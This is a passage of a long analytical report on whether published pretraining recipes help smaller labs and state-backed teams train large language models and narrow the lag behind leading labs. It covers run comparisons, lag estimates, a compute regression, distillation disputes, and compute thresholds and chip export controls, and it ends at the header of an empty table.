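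Marin also trained its model without two of the fixes that Arcee had adopted in its rush to save Trinity. The model has no dense layers at the start, and it balances its experts by a different method from SMEBU. The run still finished, so neither fix seems essential, at least with Marin's optimiser.

The team was cautious about less familiar designs. Two earlier mixtures of experts, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and one on 10 trillion, had come within 1% of their target loss without a spike. Dial reasoned that this evidence of stability would not carry over to a very different design, which would therefore need a larger advantage elsewhere to be worth using.

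### Marin's forecast and its result

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for pretraining. The team had also published a forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text.

The team roughly kept to its own plan, although the run ended 26 days before the announced date, which allowed more time than the plan needed. Dial's schedule had about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve, ending around 12 November. The run began in the third week of August and took about 11 weeks.

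There is less evidence about whether the run matched its forecast score than about whether it finished. Hall said it was lining up with the predictions, but that was in its first weeks. Outsiders can compare the public training curves with the forecast.

Anyone who does so has to allow for changes during the run. The team updated its mixture of text, later moved to a second phase of data, and twice lengthened its training sequences, all of which can move the loss for reasons unrelated to stability. Open Athena also called the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team expected to improve the model as it trained. A score better than the forecast would therefore not count as a miss, which makes the forecast easier to meet than one that could miss in either direction.

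How the finished model compares with the best ones depends largely on the training after pretraining, and Marin's experience with a smaller model is a useful guide. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, Marin's 67-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Snowball beats Marin's 32-billion-parameter model on the tests the team used when launching the earlier model, with a tenth of the compute. Yet Feuer estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

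Feuer puts Snowball at the level of GPT-OSS, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. In Marin's ranking across all its benchmarks, Snowball has an average rank of 8.13 and GPT-OSS 8.93, where lower is better. A gap of 4.14 would be needed for statistical significance, so these results support at most the claim that the two are about equal. When the ranking is adjusted for training compute, Snowball has the best average rank in its group, but its lead over the next model is not significant either. Feuer considers this way of comparing models immature.

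The released version of Snowball descends from 14 models, and the team made more than 100 in the search for it. According to Feuer, there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning, and the free software for it is less mature than what leading labs use. Other new labs have bought private data and hired large teams of engineers, while Marin had to build its own tools. A lab that can now follow a public recipe for pretraining therefore still has little published know-how for the reinforcement learning that comes next.

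### What the two runs took

The table sets the two runs side by side. Chip-hours and compute are calculated, the compute by the usual rule.

| | Arcee, Trinity Large | Marin, 535B model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 30, plus two partner companies | 10 full-time |
| Largest earlier run | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 23 billion |
| Tokens | 17 trillion | 18 trillion |
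| Chips | 2,048 B300 | 768 GB200 |
| Duration | 33 days | about 11 weeks |
| Chip-hours | 1.6 million | about 1.4 million |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Money | about $20 million for the project | donated chips |

At $3 to $5 per chip-hour, Marin's donated chip time would have cost about $4 million to $7 million. Many companies and most governments could afford that, although the estimate excludes ten salaries and the trial runs.

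Marin got nearly twice as much training compute as Arcee from slightly fewer chip-hours. Each of Marin's chips sustained about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, against about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ for Arcee's. The comparison is rough because the chips are not identical, though both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and because the rule leaves out some operations. Arcee also had to deal with early faults in the B300.

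Still, a factor of two is larger than the factor of about 1.4 saved on average by cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10%. The factor of two comes from knowing how to keep chips busy, which is the utilisation term in Cottier's cost model. Much of this know-how is in software, which goes out of date along with the chips it was written for.

Neither team made a very large jump in scale. Trinity Large used about seven times as much compute as Trinity Mini, Arcee's largest model until then. Marin's run was about 20 times as large as either of its earlier mixtures of experts, but only about twice as large as its 2025 dense model.

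### Veterans with money

Mira Murati, a former senior executive at OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and other early employees came from leading laboratories. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion from investors including Nvidia and AMD. It released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, 17 months after it was founded.

Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, came out in November with 594 billion parameters (17 billion active). According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company reported a score of 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and said this far surpassed its earlier models. The leading models scored above 50 that autumn. Comparing them with Inkling 2 Small is a little unfair because it is the small model of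 its generation, but it is similar in size to Trinity Large and Marin's model.

Thinking Machines credits its results to more efficient pretraining and a single large reinforcement-learning run on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Its pretraining could have drawn on the published recipes, what its staff had learned at OpenAI, or its own experiments. The company would probably have known how to run a large training job without the recipes, so its results are poor evidence that the recipes work for others.

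It is better evidence of what experience and money can achieve. The company had experienced people and a large budget, but it took well over a year to release a model and did not reach the frontier with it. Mint reports that Reflection AI, another American start-up, has raised more than $2 billion, but that observers expected its first open model only later in 2026.

### State-backed programmes

Governments have mostly given chips and money to people who already train models. The K2 Team in the United Arab Emirates, which trained K2-Horizon, works at a university that the government of Abu Dhabi founded. The team grew out of LLM360, an earlier project that released its models with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. It had therefore trained large models before the 2025 recipes appeared.

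Switzerland's Apertus is closer to a new entrant. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. They trained the largest version, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using several thousand Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer. By the usual rule this took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times as much as Trinity Large, mainly because the model is dense.

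The Swiss team took QK-norm and its optimiser from published work. It could not have relied much on *Kimi K2*, which appeared only two months before Apertus. The developers claimed results close to those of the best fully open models, but did not claim to have reached the frontier. A state with a supercomputer and good universities could thus manage a 15-trillion-token training run with methods that were public before the recent recipes.

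India and South Korea rely more on companies. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and promised it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Sarvam had trained only much smaller models, so among these programmes it is the most interesting test of what a fairly inexperienced team can do with state computing power. Sarvam has since released a 105-billion-parameter model, which it says it trained from scratch.

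In August 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams for state support, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI. Most had already built their own language models. As with the K2 Team, their success would show that experienced developers can go further with state support, but it would be weak evidence that recipes replace experience.

Developers that have finished models also attract further support. Arcee had already shown what it could do with $20 million. In July 2026, according to Mint, the US Energy Department joined with it to build a model for scientific research.

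### Meta's Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth suggests that chips and experience are not always enough. Meta announced the model in April 2025, while still training it, and described it as a mixture of experts with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Meta used 32,000 chips to train it, about 16 times as many as Arcee used, and its engineers had already trained OPT-175B and several generations of Llama models. Meta said the unfinished model already beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on some mathematics and science tests.

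In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release of Llama 4 Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it.

The causes are not well established. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed several technical problems, including attention that processed text in separate blocks, a mid-run change in how the model assigned tokens to experts, and problems with the training data. Meta has not publicly confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the failure had little to do with loss spikes. All three problems can occur in a run with a smooth loss curve, so a recipe for stability would not necessarily have prevented them.

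Meta also had a higher standard to meet. Dial distinguishes models meant to approach the frontier, which lose value gradually as their quality falls, from models meant to be users' first choice, which are worth little unless they match the best available. Marin belongs to the first group, and Meta aimed for the second. Trinity Large was a success for Arcee, but a model of the same quality would have disappointed Meta. Behemoth may have been better than some of the small laboratories' successful models, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

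### How new the newcomers were

None of the teams described here started a run of 15 trillion tokens or more without relevant experience. Arcee had trained one small and two medium-sized models and had partners who understood large clusters. Marin had two years of practice and had already recovered one unstable run. Thinking Machines hired experienced people, and most of the state-backed teams had trained earlier models. Sarvam and the Swiss universities came closest to being beginners, but Sarvam had built small models and the universities had a supercomputing centre with long experience of large machines.

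The third step in the argument, that published methods work for others, is therefore fairly well supported for teams that already have some experience. Arcee and Marin both reused methods from several developers, and both finished. Marin's two largest runs suggest that the gain was considerable. In 2025 the team launched a run on settings it had hardly tested and spent months repairing it. In 2026 it used tested methods and a ladder, and the run finished roughly on schedule. But it also had ten times the staff, better infrastructure and reliable chips, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from published work.

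There is almost no evidence on whether a complete beginner could train a large model from published recipes. Such a team would have to learn to operate a cluster, prepare trillions of tokens of text and recognise trouble, and these cases include no team that learned all this from documents alone. Most organisations that could pay for a run of this size can also afford to hire someone who has done one before. Hiring may cost less than years of practice, which would explain why pure beginners are so rare.

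### Runs that nobody reports

Developers seldom publish failed runs, so these cases cannot show how often newcomers succeed. If three small laboratories announce successful runs, there might have been four attempts or thirty. Investors also choose which teams to support, so the teams that get enough chips for a large run are those that already looked most likely to finish it.

Arcee, for example, described its collapsing experts only after the final attempt had worked. If that attempt had also failed, the company would have had little money left and perhaps no reason to publish a report, and the problems with its balancing method might have remained unknown.

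Marin is the main exception, because anyone can follow its runs and would have seen a failure. Its three recent mixture-of-experts runs all finished, which is more informative than three successes reported only afterwards. The sample is still small, since a team whose runs failed half the time would finish three in a row one time in eight. The runs also came from a single team that learned from each one.

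## Whether the recipes help newcomers catch up with the leading labs

A newcomer can finish a large training run and still be as far behind the leaders as before. If published recipes help others catch up, the gap between the best models and those of smaller developers should have shrunk after 2024. Several groups measure that gap by comparing open-weight models with leading companies' closed models.

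Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for the progress of second-tier developers. Most of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have much less computing power than the leading American labs. But these companies have trained large models for years, and Moonshot wrote one of the recipes. A shrinking lag would therefore be evidence that experienced developers with less computing power are gaining ground, and much weaker evidence about organisations training their first large model.

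### How far behind the open models are

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. In a May 2026 update, it estimated a lag of four months for the first five months of that year. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

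For each day in the period, the researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the last date on which no model was significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculate the index on many resampled sets of results and treat the open model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. This rule favors the open models. If the open model's score has to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag in 2026 is six months.

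The rule matters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release five months earlier, so by a strict comparison Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the difference is small enough that it could be noise, and the generous rule allows for that.

Epoch AI notes that even its stricter figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private tests may underrate Chinese models, because testers often use them through outside hosting companies, which may serve them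 in a degraded form.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured the gap in cyberattack skills separately. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, on Epoch's own cyber index.

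| Measured by | Capability | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

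The general lag has not shrunk since the recipes appeared and may have grown slightly. The cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. The October figure suggests that this narrowing may not have lasted, although the two organisations use different tests.

The lag between open and closed models fell most clearly before *Kimi K2*. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, though it did not fully catch up. R1 came out in January 2025, half a year before Moonshot described its methods. DeepSeek had published its own account of a smooth training run only a few weeks before R1, too late to explain how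 soon R1 followed o1-preview.

### What a steady lag can hide

The recipes may have helped newcomers even though the lag has stayed steady, because other things were changing at the same time. According to Epoch AI, the gap in training compute between leading American models and the best Chinese ones has grown, though not dramatically. If the leaders pulled ahead in compute while the lag stayed the same, something must have helped the followers keep up, and published recipes could be part of it. But Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap has hardly changed because the gap in total computing power has hardly changed. In that case, the recipes need not have contributed anything.

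The effect could also be too small to detect. In the cost model used earlier, cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10% is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. If the effective compute behind the best models (operations multiplied by efficiency) grows tenfold a year, that one-off gain equals less than two months of growth. If effective compute grows only threefold a year, the gain equals nearly four months. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 moves by two months when the rule for ties changes, so the smaller effect could easily go undetected.

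Timing also makes it hard to tell whether the recipes help. A developer that reads a recipe has to test it, train for one to three months and then finish the model. Arcee and StepFun described their runs only in 2026, so models that draw on their reports had barely begun to appear when Epoch AI made its estimate in May.

### How much of the lead is compute

A regression can separate some of the causes that a lag figure combines. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and calculated its training compute from parameters and tokens by the usual rule. Then they fitted the equation

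ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, after a correction for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit, unlike a score, which cannot pass 100%. β₀ is a constant, and β measures the effect of compute. δ takes a different value in each of three release periods and captures progress that all developers shared. ν, the "secret sauce" of the title, takes a different value for each major developer and captures how much better its models do than others trained with the same compute. ε covers everything else, such as the peculiarities of one model.

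The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would take a model from 50% to 69%. The same number also converts the other effects into compute. An effect of size δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ/β).

δ rose by 0.692 between the first period and the last. M is therefore 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, so reaching a given score took about 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last.

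This gain is small compared with the growth in compute at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2%. The best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6% and about 5,000 times as much compute. The difference between their scores is about 2.5 in log-odds, which the equation divides up as follows:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
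| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |

The last figure is negative because GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute. From this and similar calculations, Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

The weak point is the compute figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's estimate, also speculative, for xAI's later Grok 4. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution at the same β would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 but would still be by far the largest. The researchers also repeated the analysis without any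 of the website's estimates, and compute again contributed the most.

Technique matters much more away from the frontier. The least compute needed to score 15% on the test fell about fiftyfold over the period among major developers, and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the fiftyfold fall. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are between about 9 and 13, but the standard errors are almost as large as the effects, so these companies' true advantage could be close to zero.

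This secret sauce includes more than skill in training. When a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, the equation counts only the small model's compute, so the developer looks very efficient. Mertens and colleagues list such teacher models among the possible ingredients, along with better data, fine-tuning and engineering.

In these results, every major developer got more from its compute than small developers did, and public know-how could close some of that gap. A newcomer that wants a decent small model may therefore gain a lot from published methods. But a newcomer trying to compete at the frontier would still have to make up for having far fewer chips.

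The regression may still understate the benefit of a recipe for stable training, because it takes compute as given and includes only released models. A laboratory whose large run collapsed does not appear in the data. If a recipe lets a laboratory use ten times as much compute without the run failing, the regression counts the improvement as an effect of compute, not technique. Only laboratories that have the chips can benefit in this way.

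The data also end in March 2025, before *Kimi K2*, and come mainly from one test. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not measure the compute these models use when answering. Including them makes frontier progress depend less on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. On a test of hard mathematics problems, compute accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5.

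### Ten times less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether laboratories with so much less compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. Its answer relies on the point that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders, which also follows from Pilz and colleagues' model.

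Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to invent faster than the leaders. A shortage of chips does push followers to look for savings, and a leader may be reluctant to try a risky idea in a run that costs many times more. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. Some inventions also help more in larger runs. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important inventions, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

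The recipes offer something closer to a way of copying existing models, which can be quick. Only seven months after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came out, a small academic team came fairly close to it with a model called RoseTTAFold, knowing little more than the outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one standard measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI announced o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, in some cases with much less compute. The news that something is possible seems to help others catch up, because they then know where to put their effort.

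Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough for followers to catch up, partly because it takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers by reading the academic literature and studying open-weight models in detail. A laboratory that publishes its methods, as Moonshot did with its work on Muon and QK-Clip, therefore helps richer rivals such as OpenAI as well as poorer ones such as Arcee.

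A recipe for stable training could still favour the followers if the leaders already knew its contents. Suppose a recipe cuts a follower's failure rate from 50% to 10%, and the leader's rate is already 10%. The follower then gets 1.4 times as much training from the same compute, and a tenfold gap in effective compute shrinks to about sevenfold. With the value of β from Mertens and colleagues, this adds about 0.12 to the log-odds and raises a follower's score from 50% to 53%. Ten times as many chips would raise the score from 50% to 69%.

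This calculation covers the average quality of the models that followers finish. It excludes labs that would have finished no model without a recipe, and a recipe can make a larger difference for those labs.

Even so, the best followers are closer to the leaders than their compute would suggest. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth as much should trail by about a year. The measured lag is nearer four to six months, or perhaps eight if public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the second figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, against GPT-5's 150.0. Stable pretraining could explain some of this, but other possible explanations have more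 direct evidence.

### Learning from the leaders' models

Distillation gives followers an advantage that leaders can't easily match, since the only stronger models leaders can learn from are their own. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up.

DeepSeek publicly demonstrated distillation by using R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary ones to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least a hundred times less on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that distillation teaches particular skills more easily than general ability. For a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times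 smaller without closing it.

The student model also has to be large enough. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while its distilled students scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation therefore works best for a developer that has already pretrained a good large model or can start from somebody else's. A stable pretraining recipe makes such a student easier to build, so when a follower has used both the recipe and distillation, nobody can tell how much each one helped.

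How much the Chinese companies distil from American models is in dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |
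| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in the same month. Anthropic has not released the underlying records. It competes with these companies and supports export controls, and it argues that the companies' progress depends in significant part on American models and therefore does not show that the controls have failed.

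The volume of the exchanges suggests that they were mainly used after pretraining. If an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens and Moonshot about 34 billion. Moonshot's total is about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which it pretrained Kimi K2. That could be enough to improve a model's reasoning and coding considerably, but it could not replace pretraining.

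The three companies do not seem to have published a detailed reply to Anthropic's post. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, adds that Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research found that the model called itself Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. This is some evidence of distillation, though a model could also pick up the habit from Claude conversations posted online.

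Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers objected, citing the lack of evidence and the model's own technical innovations. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation in a statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, saying that the American claims lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If the ministry is right on the last point, distillation, like copying, runs in both directions, though it should still help the weaker developer more.

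The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic made a more specific charge in September. The company said Moonshot had secretly passed its users' requests to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, presented the answers as Kimi's and then trained on them. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in one instance, and it accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar practices.

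When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why a model so strong on general benchmarks did so poorly here. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so a developer that distilled Claude would have seen few good answers to them. But less effort on cyber training would produce the same weakness, and GLM-5.2 did worse than K3, at 24.4%.

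### People, practice tasks and chips

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as happened with lasers and the cyclotron. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, and they can bring much of the knowledge that published recipes leave out. But Epoch AI notes that people also move towards the leaders, especially from universities. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help a particular follower a great deal and still favour the leaders overall.

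Reinforcement learning after pretraining, instead of the recipes, could also explain newcomers' progress. Arcee's Trinity made its large gain in mathematics without a new pretraining run, so two models with the same pretraining recipe can differ widely in ability. Epoch AI expects labs trying to catch up to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model learns to reason in many settings partly from its own trial and error, not just from a stronger model's answers.

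Newcomers also need practice tasks for their models, which they can buy. A company that wants a model to do office work can pay for a simulated workplace in which the model attempts jobs and software scores the results. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites reports that the six leading Chinese laboratories spend over $500 million a year with American suppliers of such data. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that one supplier, Surge, sells training environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Dagher wants the American government to ban these sales, which gives him a reason to stress their importance. But the claim matters for judging the recipes, because Kimi K2 Thinking is a version of the model whose stable pretraining run attracted so much attention. If SemiAnalysis is right, its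 success owes a good deal to purchased tasks.

Some followers may also have more chips than public estimates assume. Chan (2026) lists chip smuggling, computing power rented abroad, efficiency gains and distillation among the likely reasons that Chinese laboratories stay close. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he argues that distillation cannot fully explain their progress, because they also publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Most of these causes operate at the same time in the same companies, so we cannot infer from the lag how much each one contributes.

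Kimi K3 is the best example so far of a follower that has nearly caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. But Moonshot, K3's developer, acknowledged when announcing the model that it was clearly worse to use than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

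### A recipe that nobody else has

Published recipes may also be much worse than private ones. In September 2026 Magic, a start-up that wants to build AI systems for programming and AI research, said it had a pretraining recipe more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the results but not enough detail for others to repeat them.

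Magic measured loss in bits per byte of raw text so that models with different tokenizers could be compared fairly. It tested its own models and several open ones on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems, all of which it had kept out of its training data. It then fitted a curve of loss against compute for its own recipe and used it to estimate how much compute that recipe would need to match each rival. On private code, Magic's recipe would need 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro and 31 times less than Kimi K2. On the mathematics solutions, the factor ranged from 15 to 127 depending on the rival.

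By this account, Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the version before any later training, with a run that cost about $0.5 million and used about half the compute it took to train GPT-3. A run ten times as large, costing about $4 million, then beat every open base model that Magic tested. The larger run would have used about as much compute as Arcee's Trinity Large.

These are a company's claims about its own product. An outside firm, Fireworks, checked the results for the rival models, but Magic's post mentions no outside check of Magic's results. Outsiders cannot inspect the private code. Magic generated the mathematics solutions with Kimi K3, so if Magic's training data contain much machine-written reasoning in a similar style, that test would favour Magic's models. Magic also chose its data to suit programming and AI research, and gave low priority to subjects such as local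 news. Lower loss on selected kinds of text does not guarantee a more useful model after the later phases of training.

The size of the claim is surprising, but Mertens and colleagues found gaps of up to 61-fold between developers. Those gaps were largest among small models and may partly reflect the use of teacher models. Reports from large developers suggest slower progress. Magic itself cites gains of 2.5 times for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark.

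If the claim is true, this kind of efficiency matters far more than stability. A tenfold gain would close a tenfold gap in chips, while the recipe for a stable run in the example above only narrowed it to sevenfold. The claim would also mean that the public recipes contain only a small part of what can be known about pretraining. A newcomer that followed them perfectly could still need ten or more times as much compute as a company with better private methods.

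Magic's results would not show that it had caught up with the leading labs. It compared its models only with open ones, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not release base models, and those companies may have similar methods. If they do, their real lead is larger than their advantage in chips suggests. If they do not, Magic, a start-up without a giant cluster, has found something they missed. Its recipe could then spread frontier capability much faster than any published so far, but only if it leaks, Magic's staff take it elsewhere, or others work it out for themselves.

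Magic's engineers also had to stabilise training before they could make these gains, because their first attempts to scale up kept blowing up in many different ways. They then combined dozens of changes to the model's design, optimiser, training objective and data, and found that many ideas that improved tiny models did not help large ones. A newcomer that starts from a published stable recipe could skip some of the early failures, but it would still have to find the later improvements itself.

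## What cheaper entry does to compute thresholds and chip export controls

Smaller developers have not caught up with the leading labs, but several can now finish a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens or more. The last step in the argument is that this weakens government controls on computing power, mainly legal compute thresholds and export controls on chips.

### The rules in 2026

The European Union has the lowest major threshold in force. Under Article 51(2) of its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks and may argue for an exception. If the model stays in the category, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, and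 most of the Act's exemptions for open-weight models no longer apply.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. It can also change the threshold, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Ansari also mentions a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

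The United States has no general federal compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI systems in use, lists it as revoked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure and takes effect in January 2027.

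Export controls apply before anyone trains a model. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari explains that the rules define restricted chips by their performance and cover chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Washington has since loosened part of this policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips about as powerful as the H200. The rule caps shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Arcee and Marin used, stayed under the stricter policy. Sales were slow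 to follow, partly because Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy the H200. In late February Nvidia said that Washington had approved small quantities but that the company had not yet earned revenue from them.

Compute thresholds and chip export controls are both hard to enforce. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Export controls depend on officials being able to track chips after sale, detect resale through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power, but the controls don't provide any of these abilities.

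### Where the published runs fall

The usual rule, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives a rough position for each documented run against the EU threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
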